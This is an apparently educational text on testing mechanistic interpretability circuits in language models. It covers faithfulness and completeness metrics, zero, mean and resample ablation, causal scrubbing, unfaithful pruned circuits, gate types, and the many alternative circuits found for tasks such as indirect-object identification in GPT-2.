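Each swap started from another state and tried to make the model answer "Austin". Swaps using random features never succeeded, and those using the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, succeeded at most 6 times. The groups for the starting states always came from the rules, so the test compares only the two versions of the Dallas groups.

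The rules selected more than 20 times as many features as the person did, and the two sets performed about equally well in the swaps. Both sets contain features that can push the model towards Austin, but the swap results give almost no reason to prefer one set to the other. The larger set accounts for more of the graph, which matters if the aim is to explain the original answer and not just to change it.

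Grouping features by rules still involves choices, but the rules make them explicit. For example, a feature below layer 7 can't count as "say X", however it behaves. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on a few pilot graphs and didn't measure how much the groups would change with slightly different thresholds. Of the 1,182 features in their Dallas graph, 724 were in none of the eight supernodes. Someone who edits the thresholds or writes different probes could get different boxes from the same graph. In a hand-grouped figure, these choices are harder to inspect because the researcher's criteria can change from one box to the next.

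## Testing whether a drawn circuit does the work

A swap that makes the model answer "Sacramento" shows that a group of features can push it towards a new answer. Someone who publishes a circuit diagram also claims that the drawn parts are enough to produce the behaviour, that they include every part the model uses for it, and that each of them contributes. Wang and colleagues wrote a formula for each claim and applied all three to their indirect-object circuit.

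### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. Researchers run the circuit alone by ablating every node outside $C$. $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and $F(M)$ is the full model's. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the nodes in $K$ also ablated.

$$\text{faithfulness gap} = |F(M) - F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

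$$\text{minimality score of node } v = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A small faithfulness gap is evidence that the drawn parts are enough. A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every set $K$ of its nodes, so it keeps behaving like the model when both lose those nodes. In a minimal circuit, every node $v$ has a high minimality score for at least one set $K$ of the other nodes.

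Wang and colleagues explain why faithfulness isn't enough by describing a model with two identical routes to the answer. In an invented version, route A alone, route B alone and the two together each give a logit difference of 4, while a third part, D, has no effect.

| Circuit drawn | Faithfulness gap | Highest incompleteness | Lowest minimality score, at the best $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
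| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 (for D) |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but only the second is correct. Removing A shows that the first is wrong, because the circuit drops to 0 while the model still reaches 4 through B. The minimality formula needs the set $K$ because either A or B is enough on its own, so removing A from the second circuit changes nothing unless B is also removed.

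In GPT-2 small, the faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Testing completeness in full was impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built up one node at a time to make incompleteness as high as possible. The random sets and the classes gave low incompleteness, but the sets built node by node scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them. Every head passed the minimality test, although the threshold was only 1% of the model's logit difference.

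Faithfulness alone is not enough to choose between circuits. A cruder circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, and no backup or negative name movers, has a faithfulness gap of 0.1, which is smaller than the full circuit's. Tests using random sets of heads and whole classes of heads showed that the cruder circuit was less complete, but the deliberate search found similarly bad scores for both.

Later researchers have turned such criteria into formal statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies them to six published circuits. In two of these, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model, so a published figure may include arrows that the circuit doesn't need.

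### Zero, mean and resample ablation

All of these scores depend on what replaces an ablated activation. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a randomly chosen input.

Suppose a node outputs 12 after a double quotation mark and 10 after a single one. The next part subtracts 11 and multiplies by 3 to give the double mark's logit minus the single mark's. The correct mark's logit is therefore always 3 higher. If the two kinds of string are equally common, ablating the node has the following effects.

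| Replacement | Node's value | Lead of the correct mark | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 or 10 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Zero | 0 | −33 or 33 | 16.5 |
| Mean | 11 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 12 or 10, at random | 3 or −3 | 1.55 |

Zero ablation makes the node look over ten times as important as resampling does, because the next part of the circuit is adapted to inputs near 11. Mean ablation makes the model give the two answers about equal probability, while resampling makes it give the wrong answer high probability half the time, which raises the loss more. The average logit difference is 0 under all three methods, so that measure can't distinguish them.

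Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected that later parts of the model rely on a node's average output as a constant. They instead replaced each ablated node's output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the indirect-object sentences, which always repeat a name, would have preserved information about the repetition, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They computed a separate mean for each sentence template, so the ablated heads still carried information about grammar.

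Gao and colleagues also use means, but average over all their training code. This removes anything specific to the task, including information common to all its prompts, so a circuit has to include more parts to pass. They found it much easier to get good scores with activation patching between paired prompts. One of their tasks is to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable has the same name in both prompts of a pair, so patching between them can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name, and the resulting circuits scored well without this necessary step.

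Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the part could be deleted. Resampling tests this directly because the part still outputs its usual kinds of values, but they are unrelated to the current input. Zero or the mean may be a value that the part never produces, and later parts can respond to it unpredictably.

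### Causal scrubbing

These tests concern only which parts belong in the circuit, whichever ablation researchers choose. Swapping the labels "S-inhibition" and "name mover" in the indirect-object diagram would not change any score. Causal scrubbing also tests what the parts are said to do.

The researcher writes the explanation as a second graph, in which each node computes something a person can understand, and matches its nodes to parts of the model. If the explanation is right, two inputs that give the same value at an explanatory node should be interchangeable at the matching part of the model. Applied to the string-closing circuit, the test would go roughly as follows:

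1. Choose a prompt, such as one with a double-quoted string.
2. Replace the quote type classifier's signal with the one from another double-quoted string.
3. Replace the quote detector's signal with the one from any string that opens at the same position, whether double-quoted or single-quoted.
4. Replace the inputs that the diagram treats as irrelevant with ones from random prompts.
5. Apply the same rules to the parts that feed each signal, back to the input tokens, and measure the loss.

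Step 3 tests the label "quote detector". If that node also carried information about the type of quote mark and a later part used it, the swap would raise the loss. Ablating everything outside the circuit cannot show this, because it does not intervene on the drawn nodes themselves.

Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, give a common way to score the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

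A score of 1 means that the swaps did not increase the loss. The baseline $L_{\text{random}}$ varies between studies. The study that Yao and Prakash describe uses the loss of a model that gives every answer the same logit, whereas Redwood Research calculates the baseline by shuffling the correct labels.

Redwood tested an explanation of how a small transformer decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. In this explanation, two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks whether the nesting depth ever goes negative. Specifying how the first two heads work gave a score of 88%, specifying how the third works gave 84%, and the full explanation scored 72%. More detailed explanations can be expected to score lower because they permit more swaps, and the full one combined activations from up to 51 inputs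 in a single run.

The choice of baseline makes these scores look better than they are. The original model's loss was 0.0003, so it was extremely confident. If half the sequences were balanced and the model were equally confident about all of them, shuffling the labels would give a loss of about 4.06. A scrubbed model that rated every sequence as 50% likely to be balanced would have a loss of 0.69 and still score 83%. A few months later, one of the method's developers commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what the numbers meant.

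Changes in the score are easier to interpret than a single score. In a two-layer model, Redwood tested the two-head account of induction from the "Mr Dursley" example, and the account recovered 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% when the account also let the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and included some other pathways. The two-head diagram is therefore a fair sketch of induction, but it left out much of what the heads used in that model.

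A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. An explanation can also score too well if it ignores parts that normally counteract a mechanism, such as the negative name movers. The method never became standard. In a comment, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, attributes this partly to how much effort it takes to implement and partly to how bad it makes explanations look. Another comment lists successful uses on toy models, including one where an explanation of modular arithmetic did well on the test.

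### Predicting mistakes in bracket counting

A diagram is also more credible if researchers can use it to correctly predict something nobody had observed. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction from their circuit for closing Python lists, a task where the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two.

The opening-bracket token writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds these up into an "open bracket detector". The attention head there has a query close to zero, so it attends about equally to every token. Its output is an average, which it writes to channel 1249:

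$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens so far, and $b_j$ is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A head in layer 4 uses this signal as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a learned term in the softmax that lets it attend to almost nothing. The sink takes nearly all the attention when the depth signal is weak, but when the signal is strong enough, the head writes to a channel that favours two closing brackets.

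Gao and colleagues label channel 1249 "nesting depth", but the formula gives the density of opening brackets. The two agree only if the texts are similar in length and contain no other brackets. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.15, the circuit would make two kinds of mistake.

| Text | Tokens | Opening brackets | Signal | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One bracket | One bracket |
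| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | One bracket | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | Two brackets | One bracket |

The model made both predicted errors. When Gao and colleagues put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made nested lists very long, the unpruned model closed them with only one, and the errors tracked the strength of channel 1249. The effect of length supports the averaging step in particular, because length alone wouldn't affect a model that kept a running count of brackets.

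Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse models. The dense models may average brackets in the same way, but their failure alone doesn't show this, since they might, for example, have seen few long lists in training.

The published drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges, far fewer than the model uses. The six channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, which have another 1,217 edges. They judged these parts redundant and compensated for removing them by rescaling two of the remaining signals.

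Gao and colleagues tested part of this simplification on ordinary code. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, apparently to amplify the signal from layer 2. Setting that contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's signal raised it by 0.0007. The scaled copy accounts for most, but not all, of what layer 3 adds to the channel. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without prompts designed for the task.

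### Pruned circuits that depart from the model

The pruning method that produced these circuits searches for the fewest nodes that do the task well, without checking that they do it the way the unpruned model does. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories and looked for differences between the pruned and unpruned models.

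The main finding largely held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing between "he" and "she" after a name, and for a simplified indirect-object task. Two of the three sparse models also had smaller circuits for choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation.

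Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods," the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. About 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real pronoun task. The need for more nodes is mildly reassuring, but pruning still found a circuit for a rule the original model has no reason to follow. A low task loss can't expose such a circuit, but comparing it with the full model, as the faithfulness gap does, should. On a real task, where the model and the circuit both do well, neither measure would show that they work differently.

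One pruned pronoun circuit works differently from the original model. In the original model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still succeeds because its remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. A diagram of this circuit would omit the routing step, in which the original model finds the name.

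Individual nodes also changed their behaviour after pruning.

| Task | Node in the pruned model | Same node in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Indirect object | At the last token, its sign gives the gender of the first name | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
| Question marks | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | At the last token, doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question |

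The first case is the weakest of the three. If the node is near zero for the other gender in both models, its value is higher for male names in both, and a later part could use that difference to tell the genders apart. In the other two cases, the label fits only the pruned model.

The fourth experiment tested how circuits behave on new prompts. In the simplified indirect-object task, "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could then choose the correct pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed-gender pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied on the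 second rule.

Drori ran the pruning from 100 different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero for same-gender pairs, so they had implemented the wrong rule, but others did not. Two researchers using the same model, prompts and settings could therefore publish diagrams of circuits that make opposite predictions.

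Normalisation is part of the explanation, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation step scales it back up. If a circuit writes a tenth as much towards the right token, but the whole vector is a tenth of its usual size, the logit stays the same. When Drori fixed the scaling at the original model's values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Their behaviour on same-gender pairs improved in one model but worsened in another, so fixing the scaling doesn't solve the problem.

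These results count against the pruning method, and Drori says they reveal little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. They also don't refute the bracket-counting circuit, since its predictions held in the unpruned model. But they mean that a small circuit with a low loss needs to have its predictions tested in the unpruned model before anyone treats it as a description of that model.

### The case for and against mean ablation

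Drori used zero ablation and suggests that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter who seems to have worked on similar experiments was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found that it gives larger ones. The commenter also found the evidence of nodes changing their roles very clear.

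Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Even its requirement that irrelevant nodes can take any of their usual values was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation should introduce only modest error, because pushing activations to unusual values should harm a circuit much more often than it helps. They also confirmed that the model fails without the circuit. This is the completeness test with $K$ set to the whole circuit, and it makes a full backup route unlikely but doesn't test smaller sets.

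Their argument is weaker for circuits found by search. An arbitrary ablation usually harms performance, but a pruning algorithm compares a vast number of combinations and keeps the ones that improve it. Suppose three nodes add 1, 4 and −4 to the correct token's lead, for a total of 1. A circuit that keeps only the second node looks excellent, with a lead of 4, but only because the ablation removed the node that cancels it. Another commenter on Drori's post reported similar problems in work that splits a model's weights into simpler components.

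The commenter proposes a second search for the combination of undrawn nodes whose ablation makes the loss as high as possible. In the example, this search would switch the third node back on and the lead would fall to 0. A circuit that still performs well under this search doesn't depend on a convenient set of deletions, and the commenter says that researchers then wouldn't need to fix the normalisation. Without limits, the search could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in individual inputs, so the commenter's version has to use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

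## Why a circuit that passes the tests may still mislead

A faithful circuit may be only one of several that would have passed the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this happens in a network with two internal nodes, a smaller version of Wang and colleagues' model with two identical routes. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for making many comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations.

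### Two pathways to one output

The network's input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

The output therefore always equals the input. If a researcher sets every node outside a circuit to 0, the circuit still gives the right output whether it contains only $A$, only $B$ or both.

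Choosing the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out the correct circuit, which contains both nodes, and leaves a tie between $A$ alone and $B$ alone. Swapping the two nodes doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

Setting single nodes by hand does distinguish the candidate circuits. The table shows the full network's output and each circuit's predicted output. If a circuit omits a node, its predicted output stays the same when that node is changed.

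| Intervention | Full network | Circuit with $A$ | Circuit with $B$ | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |

Setting $A$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $B$, and setting $A$ to 0 rules out the circuit with only $A$. Someone who saw only $A$ in a figure would wrongly expect the output to fail without $A$. The completeness test would also catch this.

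Here the researcher knows which nodes to change. In a large model, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the circuits that fit equally well instead of picking one, and that they run the same search on copies of the network with random weights. If the search finds equally good circuits in those copies, a good score is not evidence of anything the model learned. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic check, because a real result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

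### AND, OR and additive connections

The two nodes in this example form an OR gate, in which any one of several senders is enough to activate the receiving node. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes OR gates from AND gates, where the receiver needs all its senders, and ADDER gates, where it sums their contributions.

The kind of gate determines which experiments can find its edges. In activation patching, a researcher can corrupt an activation, by replacing its value on the original input with its value on an altered one, or restore it, by putting the original value back into a run on the altered input. Suppose a gate has two senders, both 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. Corrupting one sender at a time finds both edges if the gate is an AND, because either change switches the output to 0. If the gate is an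 OR, the same experiment finds neither edge, because the other sender keeps the output at 1. Restoring one sender at a time finds both edges of the OR gate but neither edge of the AND gate.

| Gate | Original output | After corrupting one sender | Altered output | After restoring one sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting one sender changes the output of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, because the other sender is enough to keep the OR gate's output at 1. Restoring one sender changes the output of the OR gate but not of the AND gate. Both experiments detect an ADDER gate. The names depend on which input counts as the original. If the senders were 0 on the original input and 1 on the altered one, AND and OR would be swapped in these results.

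Most automatic methods for finding circuits corrupt activations, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates, where either of two senders is enough to activate the receiver. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from a gradient miss both senders, because neither matters while the other is intact. A greedy search, which removes edges one at a time, drops the first sender it tries and keeps the second, so the search order determines which sender appears in the diagram.

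Chen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a toy circuit of six edges. Two senders feed an AND gate, two others feed an OR gate, and an ADDER gate combines the results. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output leaves out one of the OR gate's senders. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output leaves out one of the AND gate's senders, because removing the other is enough to disable that gate. Each test has two five-edge solutions, and all four omit a real connection.

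Their remedy is to run both kinds of search. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are about equally strict, because otherwise some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. In language models, they found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join different functions that the task needs. In most published figures, two arrows that meet at a box look the same for all three gates, so a reader can't tell whether removing one sender would stop the behaviour, weaken it or change nothing.

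### Many circuits for one task in GPT-2

Real models also have many circuits that pass the usual tests. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the indirect-object sentences about Mary and John. Their method learns an on-off switch for every edge and sets the edges outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

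Two of the resulting circuits ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, and share only 96. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmark tests overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance, but two random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 46 edges, and the two indirect-object circuits share about twice that many. The overlap is still far too small for either circuit to be the only one that can do the task.

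The few edges that the circuits share are important to their accuracy. The researchers repeated the search 20 times with the penalty, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone chose the correct name over 90% of the time, and three of them alone did so 86.7% of the time. These three edges form a path from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Removing them from the discovered circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit above 80%.

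The researchers nevertheless argue that no edge is necessary. When they split the sentences by the order of the two names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits without any of the three edges. But the answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either half without detecting which name is repeated. Success on each half is therefore weaker evidence than success on the whole task.

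The three-edge circuit probably doesn't work the way the full model does. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In the three-edge version, no edges lead into the head's queries or keys, so it should attend about equally to every token. If it still lowers the logits of the names it attends to, it would lower the repeated name's logit more than the other name's, leaving the correct answer with the higher logit. This would differ from the procedure Wang and colleagues described. Drori similarly found that nodes had changed roles in pruned circuits.

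Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain if the edges form a simple chain, because a single cut would break it.

Chen and colleagues say that their alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Their tests show that each circuit can do the task with everything else set to zero. To show that the model relies on each circuit, they would need to intervene in the unpruned model.

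They also offer a mathematical reason to expect many different circuits to pass the tests. If the output is roughly the sum of the edges' contributions, there are so many possible combinations of edges that some very different ones must have nearly the same sum. The task requires only that one name outscore another, so small differences between the sums don't change the answer.

Circuits vary less when they are trained to meet a stricter target. Using another pruning method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to get the task right with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% in the first group and 34.0% in the second. If a figure's caption reports only task accuracy, the circuit shown is therefore more likely to be one of many possible circuits than if it also matched the model's other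 predictions.

### Circuits that many tasks share

A diagram labelled "addition circuit" suggests that its parts are specific to addition. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of a model's parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks:

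$$\text{specificity gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

$\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The table gives results for two ways of scoring parts: EAP-IG, which averages slopes between two inputs, and RelP, which Arora and colleagues used on neurons.

| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
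|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks hardly varied between examples, but when they were found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their task but much less consistent between examples. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

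The overlap in the coarser circuits comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which suggests it has a general role.

Addition was a partial exception. Among parts that appeared in every example's circuit, ablating those that belonged to addition but not to another task removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

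The choice of scoring method also affects the diagram, sometimes more than the choice of task. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If ablating a circuit ruined performance on its task, readers also need to know what happened when the researchers ablated the circuit for an unrelated task.

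### One diagram for prompts that work differently

A single figure can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this deliberately by mixing prompts from two tasks and looking for one circuit. In one mixture, half the prompts were additions and half tested entity binding, in which the model reads which box each object is in, then names the object in one box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

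| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A reader could not tell from the mixed circuit's scores that its diagram combines two mechanisms.

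A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, wording or subject matter, for example by using active and passive versions of the same sentence. They then tested whether circuits transferred between variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the second variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

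Some of the failures may be minor, since any shortfall beyond noise counts as a failure, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on prompts that ask for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that ask for the eighth object. The result also depends on the task, as all nine pairs transferred both ways when the model only had to continue a repeated sequence.

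Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about separate mechanisms, which still need testing. Without such a check, a reader should assume a figure covers only prompts like those used to make it.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. A diagram averaged over all the sentences could therefore combine edges that rarely matter for the same sentence.

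Wu and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models on two coding tasks, one of which was to choose between single and double quotation marks. The models still used different circuits for different templates of the same task. These circuits overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may therefore only mean that sparser models reuse the same few nodes for more purposes, not that they use one procedure for each task. The string-closing diagram may also not apply to strings in very different code.

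A circuit can also change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same source. Wu and colleagues reduce this instability with CEAP. EAP-IG moves the input from the altered version to the original in equal steps and gives the slope at each step the same weight. CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second, while the slope is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 4 by the average slope of 0.25 and gets 1. CEAP gets 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, which is the true change. Across the models and tasks they tested, circuits from CEAP were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG.

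Alarming scores on individual prompts are often harmless. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is how far the preference for the right answer shifts between the altered input and the original. In one invented case, the model's shift is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, so $U$ is 5. In another, the model's shift is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, so $U$ is only 0.25, although the circuit is four times further from the model. In their experiments, the most extreme scores mostly came from prompts where the model's own shift was close to zero. A reader who sees such a score should ask for the difference before division.

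### When different edges do the same work

Different circuits don't always mean that the model uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues this from 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Jingcheng Niu worked on both this paper and *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

The models had to copy from earlier in the text. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, the right answer is "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They ran the search three times in each condition. The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare words tended to be larger. A reader who saw only the diagrams might conclude that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

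Further tests gave no reliable evidence that the circuits specialize by band. Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models' internal activations were also interchangeable between bands. Repeated searches within one band produced different edges too. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization". A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

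To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The models had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. The tests detected the difference in six models where ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different parts. In the main experiment, the transfer test could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. The researchers also didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component.

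The tests behind many published circuit diagrams include connections that the diagrams omit. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of the selected parts, rather than only the selected connections. One study found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high score on such a test therefore supports the choice of boxes much more than the choice of arrows.

The copying results weaken any argument that relies only on overlap between circuits. They are a reason for caution about the template groups that Wu and colleagues found, since circuits with almost no edges in common could still do the same computation. They also fit part of the GPT-2 evidence, where 11 shared edges accounted for most of the effect.

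They don't explain the failures that Rai, Geva and Yao report, because those circuits failed the kind of transfer test that the copying circuits passed. The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the structure of the prompt, while Rai, Geva and Yao's entity-binding prompts changed which item the model had to retrieve. Rai, Geva and Yao's repeated-sequence prompts are the closest to the copying task, and the circuits for those prompts also transferred in both directions.

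The copying results also can't explain the circuits in which Drori found opposite predictions about same-gender pairs, since circuits that give opposite answers can't be doing the same computation. Nor do the results show whether the core is specific to copying. A core that recovers 99% of a circuit's performance on copying could consist largely of parts that other tasks need too, and only ablating the core on those tasks would show whether they need it.

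## Drawing a diagram with its evidence and gaps marked

Several of these problems would be easier to spot if diagrams stated which prompts they cover and what evidence supports each arrow. A researcher can collect that information while drawing, in six steps:

1. State the behaviour and the inputs, including the competing answers and anything that stays the same in every prompt.
2. Choose the node type.
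3. Place each node by layer and token position.
4. Add an edge only if a weight, an estimated contribution or an intervention supports it, and record which.
5. Assign the stages.
6. List what the drawing leaves out and, if possible, what the omission costs.

Labelling the stages comes late because it means interpreting an existing drawing. Someone who starts with empty boxes for detection, routing and output mapping will be tempted to fill all three, even if the circuit lacks one of those stages.

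### The variable-tracking circuit

Gao and colleagues describe a third circuit from their weight-sparse models, which makes a good exercise because they only partly understand it. The model should continue a later `current` with `.add` if the Python program contains `current = set()`, and with `+=` if it contains `current = ""`, which makes the variable a string.

The two versions of a prompt differ only in this first assignment, and the variable is called `current` in every prompt. A related task varies the name, but the published description covers the fixed-name task, so the drawing's title should be "tracking the type of `current`" rather than "tracking the type of a variable".

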